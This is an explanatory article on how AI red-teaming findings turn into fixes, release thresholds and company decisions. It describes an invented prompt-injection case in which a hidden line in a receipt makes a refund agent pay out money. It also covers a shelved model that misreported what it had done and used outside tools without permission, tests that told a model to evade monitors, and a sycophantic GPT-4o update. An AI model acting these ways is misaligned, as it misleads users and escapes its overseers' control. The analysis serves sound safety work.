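# When red teaming of AI systems leads to action: authority, capacity and resources

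## What red teaming is, and the steps from a finding to a change

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary or a careless user might. With artificial intelligence, it usually means that people, or other AI models they use, write inputs meant to produce behaviour the developer has tried to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a poison, revealing a stranger's medical records or making an unauthorised payment. In a typical exercise, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, testers receive instructions on what the model must not do and then try one strategy after another to make it do those things. A finding is a specific failure that they produce and record.

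People in the field disagree about what else the term covers. In April 2025 ISO/IEC, a partnership of two international standards bodies, registered a project for a technical specification that is meant to include definitions. The narrow sense is enough for asking what happens after a test. CSET writes that red teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". Other people have to make the improvements, mainly the blue team, the people who build or defend the system under test.

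### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a table-top game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government with red as the Soviet Union, and then to the formal red team units that the Pentagon set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written to advise the US Secretary of Defense, counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams, alongside groups that played the enemy, provided that an organisation had set them up to challenge its own plans and assumptions.

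Computer security took up the same idea early. Between March 1972 and June 1973, the US Air Force evaluated Multics, a multi-user operating system, partly by breaking into it. The Air Force wanted one system for Pentagon users at every classification level, from unclassified to top secret. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) called a group of expert testers a "tiger team" and warned that such a team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that none remain. Half a century later, CSET gives the same warning about language models.

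When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had a military or security background, Majumdar and colleagues recall. Within a year DEF CON, a hacker conference, had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Findings about AI models can be harder to act on than findings in computer security. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a small change in the code often fixes a software flaw, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. For example, researchers have worked for over a decade on the problem of images altered to fool a classifier, with little progress. A red team can therefore find a problem that nobody knows how to fix.

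### Who does the testing

Company staff are closest to the people who can fix a problem. They have internal access and know whom to ask, but they depend on the employer whose product they criticise. Hired outsiders, from security firms to doctors and chemists, work under a contract that sets what they may test and publish. Government bodies test for their own purposes. CSET notes that commercial developers tend to worry about product safety, such as false or banned content, while organisations concerned with national security look for society-wide harm, including help with chemical or biological weapons.

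Independent researchers work without a contract and often without an invitation. Sinha and colleagues observe that leading AI providers' usage policies often do not protect good-faith research, so a researcher who makes a model fail may also be violating its terms of use.

The public can take part too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with the US standards agency NIST in autumn 2024, which was open to any adult resident of the United States and enrolled 457 people. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew a team from the 30 best scorers for an in-person exercise on office software. The owners of the four systems in that exercise had applied to have them tested, so each finding had at least a possible recipient. A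 nine-country challenge co-organised by the Singapore government produced data for new benchmarks and a list of areas that the government is pursuing. These results are useful, but a benchmark is a further test and does not change the model.

The effort behind a finding also varies widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The human testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and an engagement could last thirty minutes or two weeks. Some testers worked for a fixed fee or prize money, while others responded to an appeal to contribute to AI safety. In some exercises the testers only wrote prompts, and in others separate people did the prompting, judging and reporting. Testers who only write prompts may never learn what happened to their findings.

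### Six steps

Between a weakness in an AI system and a repair that works lie six steps.

1. Testers produce a finding that others can reproduce. AI models often respond differently to the same input on different runs, so a good record holds the exact inputs, the version of the model and the share of attempts that succeeded.
2. A report reaches someone responsible for the system.
3. Someone judges that the finding warrants action. This is part of triage: sorting findings by whether they are real, how serious they are and who must deal with them.
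4. Someone with authority decides. Authority here means the power to require a change, a delay or a withdrawal, and not merely to recommend one.
5. Developers or operators make the change.
6. Testers repeat the test, to see whether the failure has gone and whether the repair has broken anything else.

Majumdar and colleagues similarly ask organisations to track issues, rank them by risk, put mitigations in place and verify that the fixes cause no new problems. Without that loop, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Their loop starts when the organisation already has the finding and is willing to act on it. Steps two and four are separate here because a finding can get lost before anyone tracks it, or can be tracked when nobody has the power to act on it.

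Even the first step, the finding, may depend on how the red team's instructions are written. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises, rewrote them into 45 versions and had the same AI attacker use each version against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. A short list of findings may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the instructions weakened the attacks.

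Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI testers follow a practice from computer security. The red team must demonstrate any vulnerability it reports and argue fairly for how much it matters, and the host organisation must work with the team on a remedy. The two agree beforehand on scope and on what the team will deliver. Sinha and colleagues charted the stages described in 99 papers on AI red teaming and found none that reported this preparatory stage. Published papers don't fully show what companies do in private, so the stage may be more common in practice.

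Who receives a red team's report can matter as much as its contents. The US Navy has run a red team against its own ballistic-missile submarines since the early 1970s to find weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The Defense Science Board, which judged the Pentagon's overall record with red teams "mixed at best", singled this one out for its long life. It attributed this partly to steady funding, access to the details of the submarine programme, and direct accountability to a senior official who was outside the programme's management chain and could order corrections. In that arrangement, the same official receives the findings (step two) and can order changes (step four).

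By contrast, the findings of the Red Team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, led to little change. Its agents travelled to major airports and tried to get past security undercover. Throughout the team's existence, they found high failure rates and reported them to headquarters, but the weaknesses persisted. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), the federal office that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, government investigators found that the FAA had no procedures to ensure that anyone corrected what the team found. Admiral James Loy, responding for the agency that took over airport security, described the old system as one of "sending reports to headquarters that were never acted upon". The investigators also faulted the way the FAA organised the tests, so the problems began before the reports reached headquarters. They did not substantiate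 a former team member's charge of a deliberate cover-up.

When one company fixes a vulnerability, the fix applies only to its own system, and each developer with a similar model has to go through the steps from finding to change itself. Researchers discovered a way to make a language model reveal parts of its training data and disclosed it to OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

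### What counts as action

Retraining the model to stop the harmful behaviour is the most obvious response to a finding, but often not the quickest. A developer can instead add a safeguard around the model, such as a filter that checks requests and answers. It can narrow permissions, for instance by removing an AI agent's ability to send money or by restricting who may use the system. It can also delay or cancel a release, or change a policy, such as its terms of use or its own rules for launching products. A regulator or court with the necessary powers can legally order any of these measures.

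The Multics evaluation shows how a response can reduce risk without repairing the flaws. Karger and Schell thought that "patches" and "add-ons" could not make the operating systems of their day secure, and that the systems needed to be rebuilt with security in mind. They concluded that Multics was unfit for open use by people with widely different clearances, but that the Air Force could use it in a setting restricted to secret and top secret work. The flaws would remain, but fewer people would be able to exploit them. A similar restriction may be the best available response to AI weaknesses that have no known fix.

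An organisation can also respond to a finding by deciding to live with the risk. The Defense Science Board wanted organisations to consider a red team's results seriously and in time to act on them, but added that this "does not imply acceptance". Majumdar and colleagues likewise hold that an organisation need not address every risk its testers identify. Some failures are trivial, and some repairs do more harm than good, as when a filter that blocks a rare misuse also blocks nurses asking about drug doses. But a decision to leave a flaw in place needs an owner and a reason, preferably in writing, so that somebody can reopen it when the system gains new abilities or new users. Without a record, the decision can look the same from outside as a failure to respond, because the flaw remains in both cases.

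### An invented example

In this invented example, a company sells an AI agent that manages hotel bookings and can issue refunds. A tester hides a line of text in an uploaded receipt, and the agent pays out money that the hotel does not owe. She repeats the trick, and it works in 14 of 20 attempts. She reports this to the engineer in charge of the agent, who judges the problem serious because any customer could copy the trick. The head of product, who can overrule the sales department, orders a change. The developers make every refund wait for a human's approval, and the tester runs her 20 attempts again, along with some variations and a batch of honest refund requests.

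If the agent has 100 such problems and each step in this chain succeeds 80% of the time, given that the previous step did, testers pin down 80 of them, 64 reach someone responsible, and about 51 pass triage. About 41 get a decision in favour of a change, 33 lead to a change, and 26 end in a repair that a retest confirms (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Roughly three in four problems drop out along the way, even though each step usually succeeds.

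| Success rate of the six steps | Problems that end in a verified repair |
|---|---|
| All six at 80% | 26% |
| One at 100%, five at 80% | 33% |
| All six at 90% | 53% |
| One at 10%, five at 80% | 3% |
| One at 10%, one at 100%, four at 80% | 4% |

The 26% includes only repairs. Some of the other problems may have ended in a reasoned decision to accept the risk, so the remaining 74% doesn't necessarily reflect neglect. The table is also based on the assumption that improving one step doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful in practice. For example, a vivid, reproducible demonstration can persuade a reluctant manager and raise the odds at steps three and four, while too many new findings can overwhelm the few people who do the triage and lower those odds.

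Still, the arithmetic gives a fair idea of where effort helps most. If all six steps work 80% of the time, making testing perfect raises the share of verified repairs from 26% to 33%. If a later step works only 10% of the time, perfect testing raises the share from about 3% to 4%, while improving the weak step to 80% raises it to 26%. Better testing alone may therefore change little, especially in an organisation like the old FAA, where findings were already piling up at headquarters.

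## Deciding before the test what a result will change

An organisation can settle much of the triage and the decision before testing starts. It states what the test is for and which threat the test addresses, and agrees on a scale for how bad an answer is. It then picks the point on that scale at which something must change, names the person who will order the change, and sets a date for the results that leaves time to act on them. These choices are harder to make honestly once the results are in, because the launch may be days away and everyone involved knows which reading of the results would delay it.

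### From "the model sometimes helps" to a rule

Suppose a company plans to add web search to its chatbot on June 1. Its staff worry that a stalker could use the search to find someone's home. A red team tries this for a few days and reports that the model sometimes helps. The head of sales thinks this means the chatbot explains how people trace lost relatives, while the head of safety thinks it means the chatbot hands out home addresses. The report fits both readings, and nobody has to act under either one.

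The company could instead have written this down in April:

| What the company settles | In this example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether search can go live on June 1 |
| Threat | Someone with a name, a photograph, an hour to spare and no special skills |
| Severity scale | 0: nothing useful. 1: general advice on tracing people. 2: the right town or employer. 3: the right home address |
| Threshold | One answer at level 3 in 300 attempts |
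| Consequence | Search launches without results about private individuals until a retest passes |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety, or her deputy if she is away |
| Date | Results by May 4, four weeks before release |

The testers search for the home addresses of volunteers who have consented, so that they can check the results. Seven of the 300 attempts find the correct address. Nobody now needs to argue about what "sometimes" means. Search launches without results about private individuals, and the developers know what the retest will measure.

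If the model gives away an address in 1% of attempts, the chance of 300 attempts in a row without one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean run of 300 would therefore have let the company say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, which is where the number 300 comes from. With 50 clean attempts, the company could only have said with the same confidence that the rate is below about 6%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers behave like real stalkers, and the second assumption is hard to check. A rate of 1% also may not be low enough, since a stalker who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of getting the address.

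A strict test can also reject a model that meets the company's standard. A model that gives away an address in 0.5% of attempts, half the rate the company meant to allow, would fail this test 78% of the time. The company could permit one failure, but it would then need 473 attempts for the same confidence, which would take more of the testers' time.

### When people disagree about what counts as a failure

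In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue that red teaming works when everyone can agree that the testers have found a flaw, as when a model reveals private data or gets around a filter. They based the brief on interviews, earlier research and fieldwork at that year's public exercise at DEF CON. One of their main reservations is that red teaming works badly when the desired outcome is complex or contested, as it is for many of the harms that worry people about AI. A team that tests for "fairness" without a precise and widely shared definition will probably end up debating whether the answer it got was unfair.

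The DEF CON exercise had tasks of both kinds. More than 2,200 people worked through 21 set challenges on eight companies' language models, in 50-minute slots. One challenge was to extract a hidden credit card number, which a judge can check against the original. Participants succeeded in more than a thousand submissions. Another was to make a model assert that people of a certain group are less "valuable" than others, where value could mean general importance, moral worth or deserving human rights. A judge has to interpret the model's wording to assess such an answer. Judges accepted about half of the submissions across all the challenges.

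A company that wants to test for something contested, such as fairness, can still name the person or panel whose interpretation will count. It can then make a decision about the release without waiting for an agreement that may never come. This doesn't settle what fairness is, and the people affected may reject the chosen interpretation with good reason.

Friedler and colleagues also noticed that, because the organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, participants could not discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. Some participants said that the exercise was therefore not red teaming. Likewise, a clean run of the address search would have revealed nothing about, say, forged documents. For this reason, Friedler and colleagues warn against treating a passed test as a seal of approval. They also want organisations to have the staff, resources and governance structures for dealing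 with problems in place before any exercise starts.

### What test datasets leave out

Much red teaming of language models uses datasets of prompts or conversations designed to draw out harmful answers. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. If a company ties a threshold to that rate, whoever compiled the dataset has helped decide what the threshold means.

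For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. They searched two large online repositories, identified 107 suitable practitioners and invited 76 of them, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, stars and citations. All 22 who accepted had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about public datasets than about what large developers do internally.

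Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets and usually adopted someone else's definition of harm as a result. One participant mostly used prompts about illegal acts, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known collection because he disagreed with the labels. A third, who was building a dataset about social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. These choices may all be sensible, but a manager who sees only the final percentage will not know that anyone made them.

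Some datasets are also less varied than they look. A participant who had used BeaverTails, a popular collection with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, found that most of its sentences were rewordings of the same few. This matters a good deal for a threshold, because if 80 of 100 prompts reword one request, a developer who blocks that request can cut the success rate by up to 80 percentage points without fixing the other 20 problems.

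Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found three broad omissions. Participants tended to test for harm in general, without asking where people would use the model or what for. Nineteen of the 22 tested single questions rather than longer conversations, although a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when a user builds up to it over several turns. Participants also rarely asked who was at risk, so their datasets did not distinguish teenagers or older people from anyone else. None had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming.

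Even with the prompts fixed, participants found it hard to decide which answers counted as successful attacks. A model may refuse in its first sentence and comply in its third. It may also answer a request for bomb-making instructions with confident nonsense, which one evaluator will record as a successful attack and another as harmless. Most participants had too many answers to read themselves, so they used other language models as judges. One participant complained that such a judge could score the same prompt differently at different times. A severity scale with a written example for each level would remove some of these disagreements. In the address example, a wrong address would not reach level 3, even if the chatbot supplied it willingly.

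### How safety frameworks turn results into release rules

Several developers have published rules of this kind, known as safety frameworks, for the most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Companies promised these frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published one and that six others had promised to but had not.

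Stelling and colleagues describe a good framework as centred on two thresholds, one for a model's dangerous abilities and one for the strength of its safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached the first, the developer must have safeguards that meet the second. If the developer can't make them that strong, it pauses development or deployment until it can. Red teaming is mainly relevant to the safeguard threshold, because someone has to try to get past the safeguards to find out how strong they are.

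Developers set different thresholds for severe harm. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main set of rules, harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. An accident that killed 200 people would therefore meet the death threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explains in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that the Preparedness Framework reflects its own evolving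 practice and may define catastrophic risk differently.

None of the twelve developers combined severity with a probability. A company that wants to prevent an accident with 1,000 deaths, for example, has not said whether it would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance or only one in a million. Many thresholds for ability are also vague. Frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help is meaningful. OpenAI was more exact about AI that speeds up AI research, setting the threshold at a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No framework set a measurable limit for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one might be a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around the safeguards, which is about as strict as the rule in the address example.

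### Who decides, and whether outsiders must check

Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two more reviewed every score. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

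Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Abu Dhabi company that SaferAI had helped with its framework, with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, so the low scores don't show that the companies are worse than the industry's norm. A more informative figure is 54%, the score a hypothetical company would get by adopting the best existing provision on every criterion. Most of the twelve companies could triple their scores this way.

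On who decides and who checks, the results were uneven:

| What the framework should provide | Scores of the twelve developers |
|---|---|
| A procedure for go/no-go decisions | Ten at 50% or more, xAI and Cohere at 10% |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Anthropic 75%, three at 25%, eight at 0% |
| A management committee for risk | G42 90%, Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, the rest 0% |
| Oversight of risk by the board | OpenAI and Naver 90%, Anthropic 25%, nine at 10% or less |
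| A halt if safeguards fall short | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI 50%, eight at 25% or less |
| Outsiders repeat the tests of ability | Anthropic highest at 50%, then OpenAI at 25% |
| Outsiders repeat the tests of safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, ten at 10% or less |
| Outsiders report without suppression | All at 0% |

Most developers have a procedure for approving a release, but few have anyone with a clear duty to challenge the result. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without the group, and a board committee can reverse their decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions, though Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post exists to make those decisions or to question them. No developer had to let outsiders replicate its tests before a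 release. Where frameworks mentioned such checks, the company could choose whether to have them.

All twelve developers also scored 10% or less on using red-team findings to update their models of how harm might occur, and on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. If a red team discovers something unexpected, there may therefore be no rule that covers it.

These scores describe documents, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its documents suggest. xAI, for example, had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A draft of xAI's framework had contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August 2025, no longer had those thresholds.

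### Two decisions about OpenAI's Astra models

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that had crossed one of its highest danger thresholds. Twenty-five days later, the company confirmed that it was holding back its next model for a different reason.

The first was GPT-6 Astra. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company had meanwhile strengthened its protections against harmful use, isolated its development systems more strictly and introduced tests that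 a model must pass before staff may use it internally. These tests check alignment, which is how well a model sticks to what people want it to do. OpenAI also released Astra gradually, giving businesses access first so that they could repair their own weaknesses, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported.

Crossing a threshold called "Critical" led to more protection and a staged release. This is consistent with the if-then scheme, which requires safeguards for dangerous abilities and a halt only if those safeguards are missing. The most important question is who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and in this case OpenAI did.

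The second model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. On September 28, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company was dropping the model after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) takes the quotation in its title from the company. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* called the decision a delay, but Zeff wrote that OpenAI would turn to making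 future models safer instead.

Much of this may not have been red teaming. The two faults that Jain named affect people using a model for ordinary work, and a developer can measure them without attacking the model. One alignment test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and OpenAI counted how often monitors flagged the model's behaviour. Other tests of the same model were adversarial, such as those in which OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors or ran automated attacks on its safeguards. If the tests of GPT-6.1 were a similar mixture, red teaming may have contributed to the result, but Jain mainly described misbehaviour in ordinary use. The case is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that red teams can.

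It also shows what a company can do when its written rules lack detail. Stelling and colleagues had found thresholds for misaligned models to be among the least developed parts of every framework. OpenAI scored highest on these, at 50%, for a list of goals that the researchers considered too vague to measure. Comparing a model with its predecessor still gave the company a usable standard. But this standard changes with each release, so an acceptable model may fail if its predecessor was unusually well behaved, and almost any model would pass after a bad one.

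Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets its potentially dangerous product. Another company, or OpenAI in a worse financial year, could see similar results and release the model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A written commitment is supposed to prevent that, but the company that wrote it can usually change it. In its May 2025 policy, which received the highest score (34%) from Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it could not provide those safeguards, it would pause the training of more capable models. In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version that dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

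The earlier policy already contained an argument against holding back alone. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had a model with the same dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, the extra risk from its own model "would be small", and Anthropic might then lower the safeguards it required. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. The argument has some merit, because when a dangerous ability is already on sale elsewhere, one company's pause protects few people and may let a less careful company take the lead.

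Every developer can reason this way, so each may relax its safeguards because another has done so. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards measured against competitors could weaken across the industry. Such a clause also makes a test result harder to act on, because its consequences depend on what a rival is doing at the time. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the dropped commitments among its reasons. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

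### Fixed thresholds or judgement

People who favour fixed thresholds can point to xAI, where outsiders had no rule to hold the company to once the draft numbers were gone. A fixed threshold lets staff, customers and regulators predict what action a finding will lead to, and notice if the company doesn't take it. It also protects whoever has to deliver bad news shortly before a launch, because they are applying a rule that their superiors approved months earlier.

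The argument for using judgement is that thresholds are often wrong. A strict threshold will block some models that are safe enough, as in the address example, and a lenient one will pass models with faults that nobody listed. An attack success rate can also fall because a developer has blocked one frequently repeated prompt. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 seems to have been based at least partly on judgement, and it was the more cautious choice.

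A developer could combine fixed thresholds with judgement by treating the thresholds as a minimum. Staff would be free to hold back a model that passes, but releasing one that fails would require a written reason from a named person. Changes to the thresholds would apply only to models whose testing had not yet begun, so that no company could adjust the limit after seeing the score. This would still produce false alarms, some of them expensive. It would also depend on the developer keeping its own rule when a competitor is ahead, and Anthropic changed its mind on that point.

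## Authority and standing of red teams inside companies

A safety framework can name the person who decides on a release, but a red team's findings still have to reach that person, often through managers who want the product to launch on time. Few researchers have studied what happens to the findings along the way. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, and found that organisations weaken their own tests in three ways, which they call resistance, "mediocracy" and inertia.

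### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked the first participants to suggest others. Everyone had handled harmful AI-generated content. The researchers excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories, because their work dealt with faulty cloth, not harm to users. Of the final 17, eight worked at technology companies, two at firms that test other organisations' systems, two on government projects and five as university researchers. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

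The researchers used the first two interviews to improve the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two coders independently labelled passages in a first batch of transcripts by topic, then discussed their disagreements. The team produced 266 labels, which it sorted into 31 categories and then into broader themes. The researchers therefore identified the three obstacles from the transcripts rather than setting out to test them as hypotheses.

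### Resistance: when the product already exists

Eleven participants described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before public release. One contract tester had worked on weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The team also fabricated news of weather disasters, and managers at first found this entertaining enough to promote the product on social media. Later they were furious and ordered the team to stop attacking. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. The blue team, the system's defenders, could not fix the weakness, which was in the system's architecture.

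The other contract tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. He also described a government project in which six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns. At a company with a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up, staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

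Managers acting in good faith can still resist a finding. Suppose a flaw would cost the company $300,000 in refunds and lost business and cause its users another $700,000 of harm. At the design stage, a repair costs $100,000, so the company makes it. Once the product is finished, the same repair means rewriting code and postponing the launch, and costs $600,000. It would still prevent more harm than it costs, but the company would lose money by making it.

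Ren and colleagues attribute part of the resistance to sunk costs, the money already spent on development. The company can't recover that money whatever it decides, and the higher cost of a late repair could explain the resistance on its own. But a manager who approved the original design may also want to protect their reputation.

It also matters who weighs a launch delay against the possible harm. A product director is responsible for the launch date, while the harm may appear months later and be paid for from another department's budget. If the director both receives the red team's report and approves the launch, nobody else with any power may hear of the finding.

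### "Mediocracy": testing what the regulator checks

Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to mean that an organisation is willing to deal with harms but removes only the worst of them. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online content. His job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot would use any of the terms. At a social media company, four people split up a keyword list to check a bot that comments on users' posts, and they discussed only the words on the list.

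A word list makes test results easy to count and to defend before a regulator. But a chatbot could encourage a teenager to stop eating without using any listed word, and a team that tests only for those words would pass it. A red teamer who noticed the problem would have found something that nobody had asked them to look for and that no rule required anyone to fix.

An engineer at an online shopping company said that violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety. If a regulator punishes only the worst offender, a company gains nothing from improving once one competitor is doing worse. When every company reasons this way, the least compliant company's practices become the standard for the whole industry.

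When a test user of one company's psychological therapy system showed signs of distress, staff met the person face to face and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. Two university researchers said that people in their position often took findings directly to regulators, whereas companies generally tried to avoid regulators' attention.

### Inertia: knowing the defenders too well

A red team can also find few problems because its members think like the people who built the system. One participant said that red teamers who knew how a model had been trained tended to look for bugs along the same lines, and so attacked where the defences were strongest. A manager told the expert with the keyword list to use his imagination and skip any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. They may have done so, but the only way to be sure was to try the attack again.

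Red teamers also need the developers to explain the system, grant access and eventually make repairs, and will probably need their help again on the next product. The contract tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win had been told at the start not to be too harsh on them. A tester in that position has a reason to focus on small bugs that the developers will be glad to hear about.

Experts who stand in for users can introduce their own bias. The therapy company brought in psychologists, who advised it on questionnaires. These were sound in themselves, but users found them confusing or annoying coming from a chatbot. When Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect, they got vague answers, such as teenagers or "only consumers".

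### What seventeen people can show

Interviews like these can establish that something happens and suggest why, but not how often it happens, in China or anywhere else. Participants who recommend acquaintances may recommend people who share their view of the job, and the first two interviewees had the same role, field and team size, so they may well have been colleagues. Much of the most vivid evidence comes from three people. The two contract testers both spoke about false weather warnings and may have been describing the same project.

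The study also relies mainly on red teamers' accounts. A manager who halted an attack might have said that the team had exceeded its brief, or that pausing live sensors was dangerous. One participant was a product manager, but the researchers did not interview the managers or defenders involved in the disputes that other participants described.

Some of the findings probably depend on the country. Government keyword lists are part of China's system of content control, and an American company would narrow its tests in some other way, if at all. The cost of late changes and the dependence on colleagues' goodwill have little to do with Chinese law, so they are more likely to apply elsewhere.

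### Evidence from Western companies

Research reviewed by Ren and colleagues describes similar pressures on AI ethics staff at Western technology companies. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that these staff struggled to get attention when a launch was near, to quantify their concerns for managers who worked with metrics, and to keep useful relationships through reorganisations. Raising a concern became a personal risk. Widder and colleagues found that companies treated ethics work as a low-status chore and often gave it to women or other underrepresented staff. Like red teams, ethics staff bring unwelcome news to people who outrank them, though they don't necessarily attack systems.

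In the best-documented case about testers, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025. The update turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, however, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it based on those users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

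OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". The testers were doing informal checks, not red teaming. They had not identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, so the decision-makers had to weigh a vague unease against favourable numbers. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone silenced the testers. The decision-makers heard their concerns and launched anyway, partly because the company had no test for sycophancy that could have quantified the testers' impression.

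OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and user tests looked good. Until then it had used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to stop releases. Sixteen months later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray reported that the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception. The decision is consistent with the promise, though OpenAI might have made the same decision without it.

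### What testers and the tested owe each other

Sinha and colleagues want AI testers and their hosts to agree on terms beforehand, as in computer security, where the document is known as the rules of engagement. They list these duties for each side:

| Subject | Tested organisation | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Defines the scope, the likely attackers and what the team should deliver | Contributes its experience, then follows the rules and the host's priorities |
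| Legal risk | Protects good-faith testers, for example through reward schemes and research exemptions | Acts in good faith and stays within the agreed limits |
| Publication | Has a disclosure policy and permits publication after a grace period | Reports flaws in line with that policy |
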